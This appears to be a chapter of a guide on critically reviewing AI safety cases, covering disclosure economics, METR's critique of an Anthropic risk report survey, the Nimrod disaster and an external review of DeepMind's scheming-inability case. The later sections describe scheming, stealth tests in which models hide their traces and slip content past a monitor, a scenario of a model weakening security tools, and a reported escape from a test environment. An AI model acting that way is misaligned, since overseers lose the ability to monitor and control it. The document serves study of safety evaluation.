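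In a simple example, ten developers have models that score from 1 (most dangerous) to 10 (safest) on a test, one at each score. At first, a regulator assumes that any developer that doesn't publish its result has an average model, with a score of 5.5. Developers with scores of 6 or more therefore publish, because doing so raises the regulator's estimate of their models. The remaining scores run from 1 to 5 and average 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish too. The average then falls to 2, the developer with a 3 publishes, and this continues until only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and once it is complete, the regulator can treat silence as the worst possible score.

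Unravelling depends on four assumptions. Readers must know that the developer has a result. They must be able to check a published result, so that the developer cannot get away with lying. Publishing must have no drawbacks of its own for the developer, which is untrue where there are legitimate reasons for secrecy. And readers must assume the worst when a developer withholds a result, which a busy official or customer may not do.

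In AI the first assumption is the weakest, because a developer that says nothing about a test may never have run it. Safe models pass the test described earlier 90% of the time, and unsafe ones 20%. If the reader knows that M's developer ran it once, silence means that M failed, and the probability that M is safe falls from 50% to 11%. If there is only an even chance that the developer ran it, silence has a probability of 55% for a safe model and 90% for an unsafe one, and the probability that M is safe falls only to 38%. A rule requiring developers to list every test they run, even without the results, would therefore make silence much more informative.

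### When the developer designs the test

A developer that hides nothing and never lies can still gain by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate but must report the full outcome. The judge would convict 30% of defendants after a perfect investigation, but convicts 60% after the investigation that suits the prosecutor best.

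Suppose 30% of models are safe and a regulator approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer's ideal test passes every safe model and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 60, knowing that half are unsafe.

The regulator has gained nothing from the test. It would have been right about 70 of the 100 models if it had refused every application. When it approves the 60 that pass, it is wrong about 30 of them, so it is still right about 70 of the 100. The developer gets all the benefit even though the regulator reasoned perfectly.

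A regulator can lead the developer to run a stricter test by raising the bar for approval, without specifying the test itself. If the regulator approves only models that are at least 95% likely to be safe, the most lenient test that meets this bar passes about 2% of unsafe models. Total approvals drop to about 32% of models, just above the 30% that deserve approval, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 2.3 to 44.

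These assumptions are more favourable to the reader than the conditions in most real safety cases. Here the developer chooses the test knowing no more about the model than the regulator does, the regulator knows exactly how lenient the test is, and the result is disclosed whatever it is. If the developer can rerun the test in private, the reader also has to apply the discount for repeated tries.

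### Making a bluff unprofitable

Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad product, largely by convention. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) instead derived the acceptable chance from the applicant's finances. An applicant who knows that its product is bad will still apply if the chance of passing by luck, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the test. To deter such an applicant, the regulator must keep that chance below the cost of the test divided by the profit.

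*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to earn only $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't apply, and approvals are trustworthy. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect to earn $50 million from the same trial, so it applies. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the trial passed 80% of effective drugs, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

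Suppose M's developer spends $2 million on testing and writing the safety case, and expects $400 million in profit from release. To deter the developer from applying if it knows M is unsafe, the regulator would have to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model below 2/400, or 0.5%. The test described earlier passes 20% of unsafe models, so the developer could expect to gain $78 million by applying. With that test, only an application cost above $80 million would deter it. Drug companies are easier to deter because trials are expensive. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov calculated that a significance level of around 15% would be enough for an average late-stage trial.

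The rule assumes that the applicant knows the quality of its product, pays for the test before seeing the result, cares only about expected profit, and can't sell without approval. The regulator must also know the costs and profits and stick to its announced standard. A later paper, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), allows for applicants that are unsure about their product and derives a similar rule. But the threat of losing $2 million can't deter a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. In this more common case, a strict test helps only by failing more unsafe models.

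Developers may also keep testing until they get a good result. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, designed rules for applicants who can stop testing whenever they like. One simple way to apply the idea is to keep a running score, starting at 1, and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each new result. If M is unsafe, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the developer continues. With the example test, a pass multiplies the score by 4.5 and a fail divides it by 8. Four straight passes would take the score past 200, but with one fail the developer would need five passes. The guarantee holds only if every result counts towards the score, including fails, and if the pass rates used to calculate the ratios are right.

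### Admissions against interest

Selective reporting makes a favourable report weaker evidence and an unfavourable one stronger evidence. If M's developer could try five versions of the test and would admit failure only if M failed all five, a safe model would lead to an admission once in 100,000 attempts and an unsafe one about a third of the time. An admission would therefore count about 33,000 to 1 against safety, compared with 8 to 1 for a single failed test. Kamenica and Gentzkow found the same pattern in their prosecutor example. The investigation that suits the prosecutor best never clears a guilty person, so the judge can be certain of innocence when the result favours the defendant.

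Real admissions rarely deserve that much confidence, since a developer may misread its own results. But a reader can generally accept an unfavourable finding at close to face value while discounting a favourable one from the same report. The exceptions are admissions that do the developer little harm or that benefit it, as a high hacking score can. A company may also admit to an incident that a journalist is about to report, in which case readers learn little about how open it would otherwise have been.

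An admission is also evidence only of the thing admitted. Anthropic's disclosure about its biological weapons filters is almost no evidence that its other filters work, so a reader should apply the usual discount to the rest of the report.

Arena wanted the benefit of private testing to look small, so its figure of 11 points is good evidence that the benefit is real. But Arena published the figure as part of an argument that critics had exaggerated, so 11 points is better treated as a minimum for those conditions than as a best estimate.

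### Should the author matter at all?

Some people object to discounting a report because of who pays its author. They say that an argument is good or bad whoever makes it, and that the discount is a personal attack in place of a reply. They are right about any step that readers can check for themselves. The developer's profits have no bearing on whether a calculation in M's safety case is correct, or on whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

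The reader has to take the developer's word for much of a safety case, including how the testers worked, which results the authors left out and how often they changed the method. The developer's commercial interest is evidence about these things. That evidence loses most of its value once the developer hands over the complete records, because the reader can then check what happened.

Doctors have had the same dispute. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) wrote summaries of fictitious trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. They varied the quality of each trial at random between low, medium and high, and also varied the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the US National Institutes of Health or was missing. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports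 that 269 of the 503 specialists the researchers approached took part and each judged three summaries.

The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in better trials. But whatever a trial's quality, company funding made them rate it as less rigorous, trust it less and hesitate to prescribe the drug. The researchers were concerned that even large, well-designed trials lost credibility. They argued, in a passage quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), that rigour should be a primary determinant of belief, rather than the funding statement. However, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on their confidence.

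The editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, which published the Kesselheim study, agreed with the study and wrote that doctors should rely on the quality of the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's blog, sided with the doctors, arguing that a company can slant a trial even if it is randomised, blinded and large. The Cochrane review later supported this argument. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* also considers some discount rational, but notes that nobody can say precisely how large it should be.

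The doctors' discount was reasonable because a short summary can't show whether the company registered its outcomes or shared its raw data, so they couldn't tell careful sponsors from careless ones. A reviewer of a safety case can ask for this information. If M's developer fixed its questions in advance, listed every test it ran and handed over the logs, its pass deserves a ratio close to the full 4.5. A rival that reports the same pass but won't say how many versions it tried might deserve 2.2, or 1.5 if there are signs that it tried several. A flat discount would give both companies the same ratio, and M's developer would have no reason to be as open next time.

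## Checking the figures and wording for choices that favour the developer

A reviewer can start by checking the developer's own numbers before asking for new data. Every figure in a safety case depends on decisions about what to ask, whom to ask, what to count and where to set the limit. The developer usually makes all of them, and each can move the result in the developer's favour.

METR did this kind of close reading on two Anthropic documents from 2026, with access to non-public material. Both documents dealt with the risk that AI models will take over research and development (R&D), including AI research, and speed it up so much that new dangers arrive before anyone is ready for them.

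### A survey of 16 colleagues

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's usual tests, so they no longer helped to show this, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that ruling the capability out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

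Anthropic gave METR the questions privately, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* quotes several of them. The most important was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. This question was chosen because one threshold in an older version of Anthropic's rules was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher.

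The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, they would have given the same answer as if they had put it at 1%, so the survey can't support a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also considered it plausible that three parts of the survey's wording would nudge staff towards understating what the model could do. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and the opening told staff that Anthropic would use their answers in deciding whether to rule out ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to tell people what a survey was for, and it classed the wording as a minor issue.

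Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had lowered their view of the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But Anthropic did not hold similar conversations with the 11 who gave the reassuring answer, and some of them may have misread the question too.

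Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe that a model could replace a researcher, 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. Three of the 12 then give a worrying answer by mistake, and one of the 4 gives a reassuring answer by mistake, so the raw count is six worrying answers. If the company speaks only to those six employees, it corrects three mistakes and reports three worrying answers, when the true number is four. Each correction is right, but the count is too low because nobody spoke to the employee who gave a reassuring answer by mistake.

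Anthropic then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it counted the reply as a no. METR's more accurate version was that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. This one answer out of 16 matters because Anthropic was claiming unanimity, and the person was one of those whose first answer was worrying.

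The report also left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements that staff had considered. Without that word, readers would think staff had ruled out replacement even after major improvements to the model's tools, which nobody had asked them about.

Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if the 15 who answered had been randomly selected, a result of 15 to 0 would be compatible with up to about 18% of research staff holding the opposite view. Anthropic could have surveyed more people, since it polled 130 of its research staff on a related question in March, according to its *When AI builds itself*. But a larger sample would not have fixed the main weakness. After running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR doubted that people can judge such effects on their own work. It especially doubted that employees could estimate the most a model might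 achieve if they had spent little time with it.

### A claim narrower than the danger

METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk could be considered low for the time being because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, the danger Anthropic described could still arise.

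Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for every other field, assuming that models would automate AI research before fields such as weapons research. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence from the other fields.

A reader can catch this kind of gap without private data by writing the danger and the tested claim side by side. For M, the invented chat model, the danger might be that M helps someone make a pathogen, while the tested claim is that M can't write a complete set of instructions. Even if that claim is true, M could still correct the one mistake holding someone back.

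The report's words for the level of risk also need checking. METR's list of the February report's main claims includes both that the risk is "low for the time being" and that it is "very low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for automated research stayed at "low" in the next report, though with noticeably less conviction. Compared with February's "very low", that rating would be a rise. Readers can't tell which comparison is right without a number or definition for each phrase.

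### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this largely on evidence from outside the report: its own tests, and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and other internal results, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

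The difference matters because much of the outside evidence came after the decision it would have to justify. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, there had been no months of harmless public use, so the company had only the survey and its internal data. METR did not think the published part of that evidence was adequate. Harmless use after release doesn't show that the safety case was sound.

Anthropic may also use a similar survey on a stronger model, perhaps one that it never releases to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and that it had no plans to release. If the survey of such a model were weak, there would be no record of public use to make up for it.

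Readers should give the survey a likelihood ratio (see the previous section) close to 1, because a model that could nearly replace a researcher could easily have produced the same result. Most of their confidence should come from the outside evidence. A developer that quotes METR's agreement as an endorsement of its report is taking credit for evidence that the report didn't contain.

METR's severity ratings are easy to misread because it reserved "critical" for problems that would make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It agreed with that conclusion on other grounds, so it rated none of the flaws critical. It rated the wide answer band and the doubts about employees' judgement "significant", and the follow-ups, the framing and the sample size "minor". METR added that, without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated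 some issues critical.

There are also two versions of the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but let both appear without redactions. METR wrote the original version about the report as it first received it, and found a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the survey. METR wrote the updated version expecting Anthropic to correct the sentence about unanimity and restore the word "modest", and has no issue with the presentation in that version. METR recommends the original version. Someone who opens only the updated one will find the missing answer in a footnote and an appendix.

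### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the question had changed from whether a model could replace a researcher to how much AI was speeding up research as a whole. In the public version of its Risk Report that month, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

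The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to the limit, or that the company thought the limit might already have been passed. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but hardly enough for "not yet" to convey the doubt.

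An error of that size would be unsurprising, since the pace of AI progress is hard to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, gave a main estimate of about 1.9, but Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The choice of models can also affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the models Anthropic has released could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. That is hard to argue when the unreleased models are included.

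### What depended on the factor of two

The figure mattered because a doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect on 8 July, the company would cross its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross the threshold if AI capabilities advanced at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of earlier progress in one year, so a ninefold yearly improvement would become 81-fold (9 × 9).

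If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to obtain a full external review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covered it. Anthropic also planned further measures, including stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development. Development would not have stopped automatically, but Anthropic had promised to delay it as needed if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. The delay would have lasted until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

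As long as Anthropic judged itself to be below the threshold, it did not have to arrange an external review unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, asked for one. thezvi noted that the trust had not done so. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR the private version, and the public learned about the gap in wording from METR's review.

### How the threshold had changed

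Anthropic had revised this threshold twice in the five months before the August report. The February version of the policy described AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and that the company had intended the first.

This choice made a large difference. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Some progress comes from training with more computing power, so better methods would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding those methods also takes computing power for experiments. If people and computing power contribute about equally, researchers would have to work about four to nine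 times as fast (the square of two to three). Cotra's estimate rises to about ten times after several months, because the easier discoveries run out sooner.

Doubled productivity is therefore much easier to reach than doubled progress. In the March poll of 130 staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Such self-reports are rough evidence, but if the limit had referred to productivity, they would have put the company well past it a few weeks before the company ruled out that interpretation.

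Anthropic's explanation is still credible, since "AI progress" more naturally describes what models can do than how much each employee produces. But Anthropic described the revision slightly differently in two places. On its website, it said that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it said much the same but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

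The August report covered Anthropic's models up to a week after the July revision took effect. The revision excluded steady or slowing overall progress from the threshold, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. The timing invites suspicion, but this change probably didn't decide the August verdict. The exclusion covers only steady or slowing progress, and a LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, notes that the August report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly.

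METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed the "early warning threshold". Cotra reports that by early November Anthropic had said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the separate assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

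The filing is a useful comparison because investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so the company has a reason to err towards disclosure there. But the filing came three months after the risk report, and the pace may have changed in that time. A later, more alarming document is strong evidence of slanted wording in the earlier one only if the company already had the same facts when it wrote the earlier one.

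### A checklist for numbers and wording

The problems in the two Anthropic documents can occur in any safety case. Each problem could have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer should ask the developer about it rather than treat it as proof of bias.

| What to look for | Possible innocent explanation | Question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer moved or redefined a threshold | The old wording was ambiguous or missed the real danger | Would the model have crossed the old threshold, and what results did the developer have when it made the change? |
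| The most reassuring answer covers a wide range of risk | The author wanted a quick survey and expected clear-cut views | What percentage would each person give if free to name any? |
| The developer rechecked only the worrying results | Those results showed signs of a misunderstanding or a software fault | What happens if someone neutral rechecks a random sample of the reassuring results in the same way? |
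| The developer counted a missing result as favourable | The person's other comments made their view clear | Does the conclusion survive if every missing result counts as unfavourable? |
| A figure falls just on the safe side of a limit, or words replace the figure | The best estimate really was below the limit, or the exact figure is confidential | What are the unrounded figure and its margin of error, and how likely does the developer think it is that the true value is over the limit? |
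| The public version is more confident than the private one | The developer removed trade secrets, and some of the doubt went with them | Does an outsider who has read both versions agree that they express the same degree of doubt? |

Some of these checks need only arithmetic. Suppose M's developer asks it 200 dangerous questions and reports four harmful answers, or 2%, against a limit of 5%. An appendix mentions that the software crashed on ten of the questions, and the developer counted those as refusals. If M had given harmful answers to all ten, the rate would have been 14 in 200, or 7%. That worst case is unlikely, but the missing results could change the verdict, so the developer should run those ten questions again.

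Reviewers need private records to answer other questions. A reviewer who wants percentages instead of broad answer bands, for example, needs the respondents to answer again. Their managers should not see who said what, because METR worried that employees feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey.

A single favourable choice is weak evidence of bias, but a series of them is stronger. If six judgement calls were independent and each equally likely to help or hurt the developer, all six would help it only once in 64 cases. In the February survey, the answer band, the title, the table's label, the follow-ups, the missing answer and the omission of "modest" all made the risk seem lower. But these choices were not independent, because the same people probably made several of them with the same expectation in mind. A reviewer looking for bias also tends to notice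 the choices that helped the developer and overlook those that didn't, so it is fairer to list every choice before working out whether each one helped.

Openness counts in the developer's favour. Anthropic disclosed in the documentation for Opus 4.6 that five employees had first answered differently, and it gave METR the survey questions that METR then criticised. A developer that wanted to hide the problem could have published only the final count. This suggests confirmation bias is a better explanation than an attempt to mislead, although the survey is equally weak evidence under either explanation.

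If the developer won't answer a question, the reviewer can assume the least favourable reading that the text allows and see whether the verdict changes. For the February survey, the reviewer would assume that every employee who answered "unlikely" meant 49%, and the survey then couldn't support "very low". For the August report, the reviewer would treat 1.97 as 2. METR's judgement that catastrophic risk was low would stand, but Anthropic would have had to accept an outside review if the report's redactions were significant.

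## Testing the argument by building the case against it

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about 18 months earlier. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the first two phases, a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. According to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

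Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed XV230, a hot duct close to fuel, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

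Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that had no reason to read the reports closely. An adviser who had looked for hazards that nobody had dealt with would probably have found the fatal one, since BAE had never marked it as resolved.

A document written to show that something is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said this tended to happen with military safety cases, because the people writing them argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors then checked the process and not the substance. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in its guidance for inspectors.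 A reviewer can counter the problem by trying to show that the system is unsafe, or at least that its developer hasn't shown it to be safe.

### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried this on a document that Google DeepMind had published in May 2025. It concerned the model Gemini 2.5 Pro and the danger of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued in two steps:

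- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowing enough about its own circumstances, such as how staff monitor it, to make use of them) and the stealth of a top human.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both steps are right, the conclusion follows. For the first step, DeepMind relied on earlier literature and on reasoning about how an attack might go. It supported the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

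The first step is easy to overlook because it involves no test results, but it can greatly change how confident a reader should be that the model is safe. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and treats these as independent. The reader can then be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one, which is enough for safety if severe harm requires both. If either ability is enough to cause severe harm, the model is safe only if it lacks both, and the reader's confidence drops to 64%.

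Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. Some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the first person to speak wouldn't set the direction for everyone else.

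### Settling what the claim means

The team then tried to work out what DeepMind was claiming and which decision the claim supported. DeepMind mainly claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text dealt only with harm through scheming. Read literally, the claim also covered accidents and misuse, for which DeepMind offered no evidence.

It was also unclear who would use the model. DeepMind said the argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind's own staff or all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. If the whole company used the model, a mistake could reach billions of people, so the same evidence would justify much less confidence.

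DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case. Elsewhere it had described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers couldn't test the claim without a threshold, so they set one at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on a New York AI safety law and a scale used by Britain's National Protective Security Authority. This was reasonable, but it meant the claim they tested was not quite the one DeepMind had made.

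### Making a separate list of routes to harm

Anyone who reads a developer's list of dangers first tends to judge the items on it and overlook what is missing. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause severe harm before comparing their findings with the developer's. Their own analysis wasn't fully independent, because they had already read DeepMind's paper, which describes three routes to harm in which a model sabotages computer code, research or people's decisions.

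The reviewers developed four scenarios. A misaligned model could cause harm directly, or it could quietly weaken security tools so that a more capable successor could later get past them. Staff could rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understood their own systems well enough to notice a fault. An employee could also give a model too much access by mistake. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live service. A colleague approves the change because the summary sounds plausible and the automatic checks pass, and an ordinary change in traffic then brings down part of Google's cloud business.

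That last scenario requires neither stealth nor situational awareness, so it could happen even if DeepMind's test results were entirely correct. DeepMind could fairly answer that it set out to rule out scheming, not human error. It would then have to narrow its main claim, and someone deciding whether to deploy the model would need another argument to cover mistakes. The reviewers rated such scenarios moderately plausible. Another of them began with a badly isolated test environment, and OpenAI's research model escaped from its test environment three months after the review appeared.

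### Listing the defeaters

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for a defeater at every step and then criticised each other's lists. The combined list has 20 entries, and DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them. These four give an idea of the range:

| DeepMind's claim | Defeater | Who raised it first | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned | The evidence concerns only harm through scheming | The reviewers | Narrow the claim, or add arguments about other routes |
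| Ordinary oversight would stop a model without top human-level stealth | A model may act too fast for people to step in | DeepMind | Assume that less stealth is enough, or show that oversight works on AI agents |
| Staff will oversee models at least as well as they oversee people | Saving money may lead the company to oversee models less | DeepMind | Limit the safety case to settings with specified oversight |
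| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed in real use | The tests mainly examined the model without the tools and other software around it in real use | The reviewers | Test the whole system, or limit the claim to what the tests covered |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out three ways a developer can respond to a defeater: show that it is mistaken, fix the problem, or openly accept the remaining risk as part of the decision to deploy. If the doubt is serious and none of these is possible, the safety case has failed. DeepMind acknowledged its ten defeaters and maintained that its argument would hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. DeepMind deserves credit for candour, but an unanswered objection weakens a safety case just as much when the developer finds it as when an outsider does.

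Reviewers also need to record where each defeater came from. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form that identifies the affected claim and separates objections based on real incidents from hypothetical ones. It is harder for a developer to dismiss an objection as far-fetched when it is based on a real incident, though a hypothetical objection can still be decisive.

### Attacking one premise with real incidents

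The first step of DeepMind's argument relied partly on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary checks stop everyone but the most skilled saboteurs, a model facing similar checks would need comparable skill to cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases where ordinary checks had failed.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the harm came from a single change that people with privileged access made without hiding anything, and that the usual controls failed to stop. A misaligned model with the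 same access might therefore need far less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and nobody died, so it wasn't severe harm by their definition. Under DeepMind's looser description, it is doubtful that even the CrowdStrike outage significantly harmed humanity.

Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with sabotage. Companies make enormous numbers of changes, and the few disastrous ones that get through don't show that somebody could produce one on purpose. But a saboteur can search for the weak point that an honest engineer hits only by bad luck. The review also mentions Société Générale, a French bank where a trader deliberately hid his bets, a case closer to DeepMind's concern. The examples refute the premise as DeepMind worded it, at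 least under the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done similar damage. DeepMind could repair the premise by naming the controls it relied on and giving evidence that they stop deliberate sabotage.

The reviewers also checked DeepMind's references, which any careful reader can do. DeepMind had labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees had worked in the past. DeepMind supported the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness by citing an expert consensus and two works. One of these works also describes ways a model could go wrong without situational awareness.

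### Grading the evidence

The reviewers thought in terms of likelihood ratios when they graded the test results. They published verbal grades instead of numbers because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The grades ranged from strong support for the claim to evidence against it.

They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that current models did not reliably show the particular signs of situational awareness DeepMind tested for. They found only weak support for the broad claims that the model would lack these abilities in real use. There, it may have a memory of earlier sessions, access to internal documents and software that links many small actions together. Any of these could supply what the model lacked in DeepMind's tests.

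The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose each distinct test a model fails doubles the odds that it lacks situational awareness. Eleven failures would multiply the odds by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8.

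The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests quite informative. In one, the model had to hide the traces of its actions, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. In another test, models tried to steer people's decisions without being noticed, and succeeded between 35% and 56% of the time. The reviewers counted that result as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, though the test measures persuasion as much as stealth.

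The two graders said that grading made them think harder about the evidence but that the grades were not directly useful. They recommend grading only if time permits. The distinction between narrow and broad claims seems more useful than their recommendation suggests, because it shows a decision-maker exactly where the evidence stops supporting the argument.

### Three counter-cases

A counter-case combines related defeaters into one argument with its own claim and evidence. This helps a reviewer see which defeaters matter and how they fit together, which a list of 20 doesn't show. For M, the invented chat model, a reviewer might argue that the developer hasn't shown that the filter works outside English, and support this with the testers' logs and figures on which languages M's users write in.

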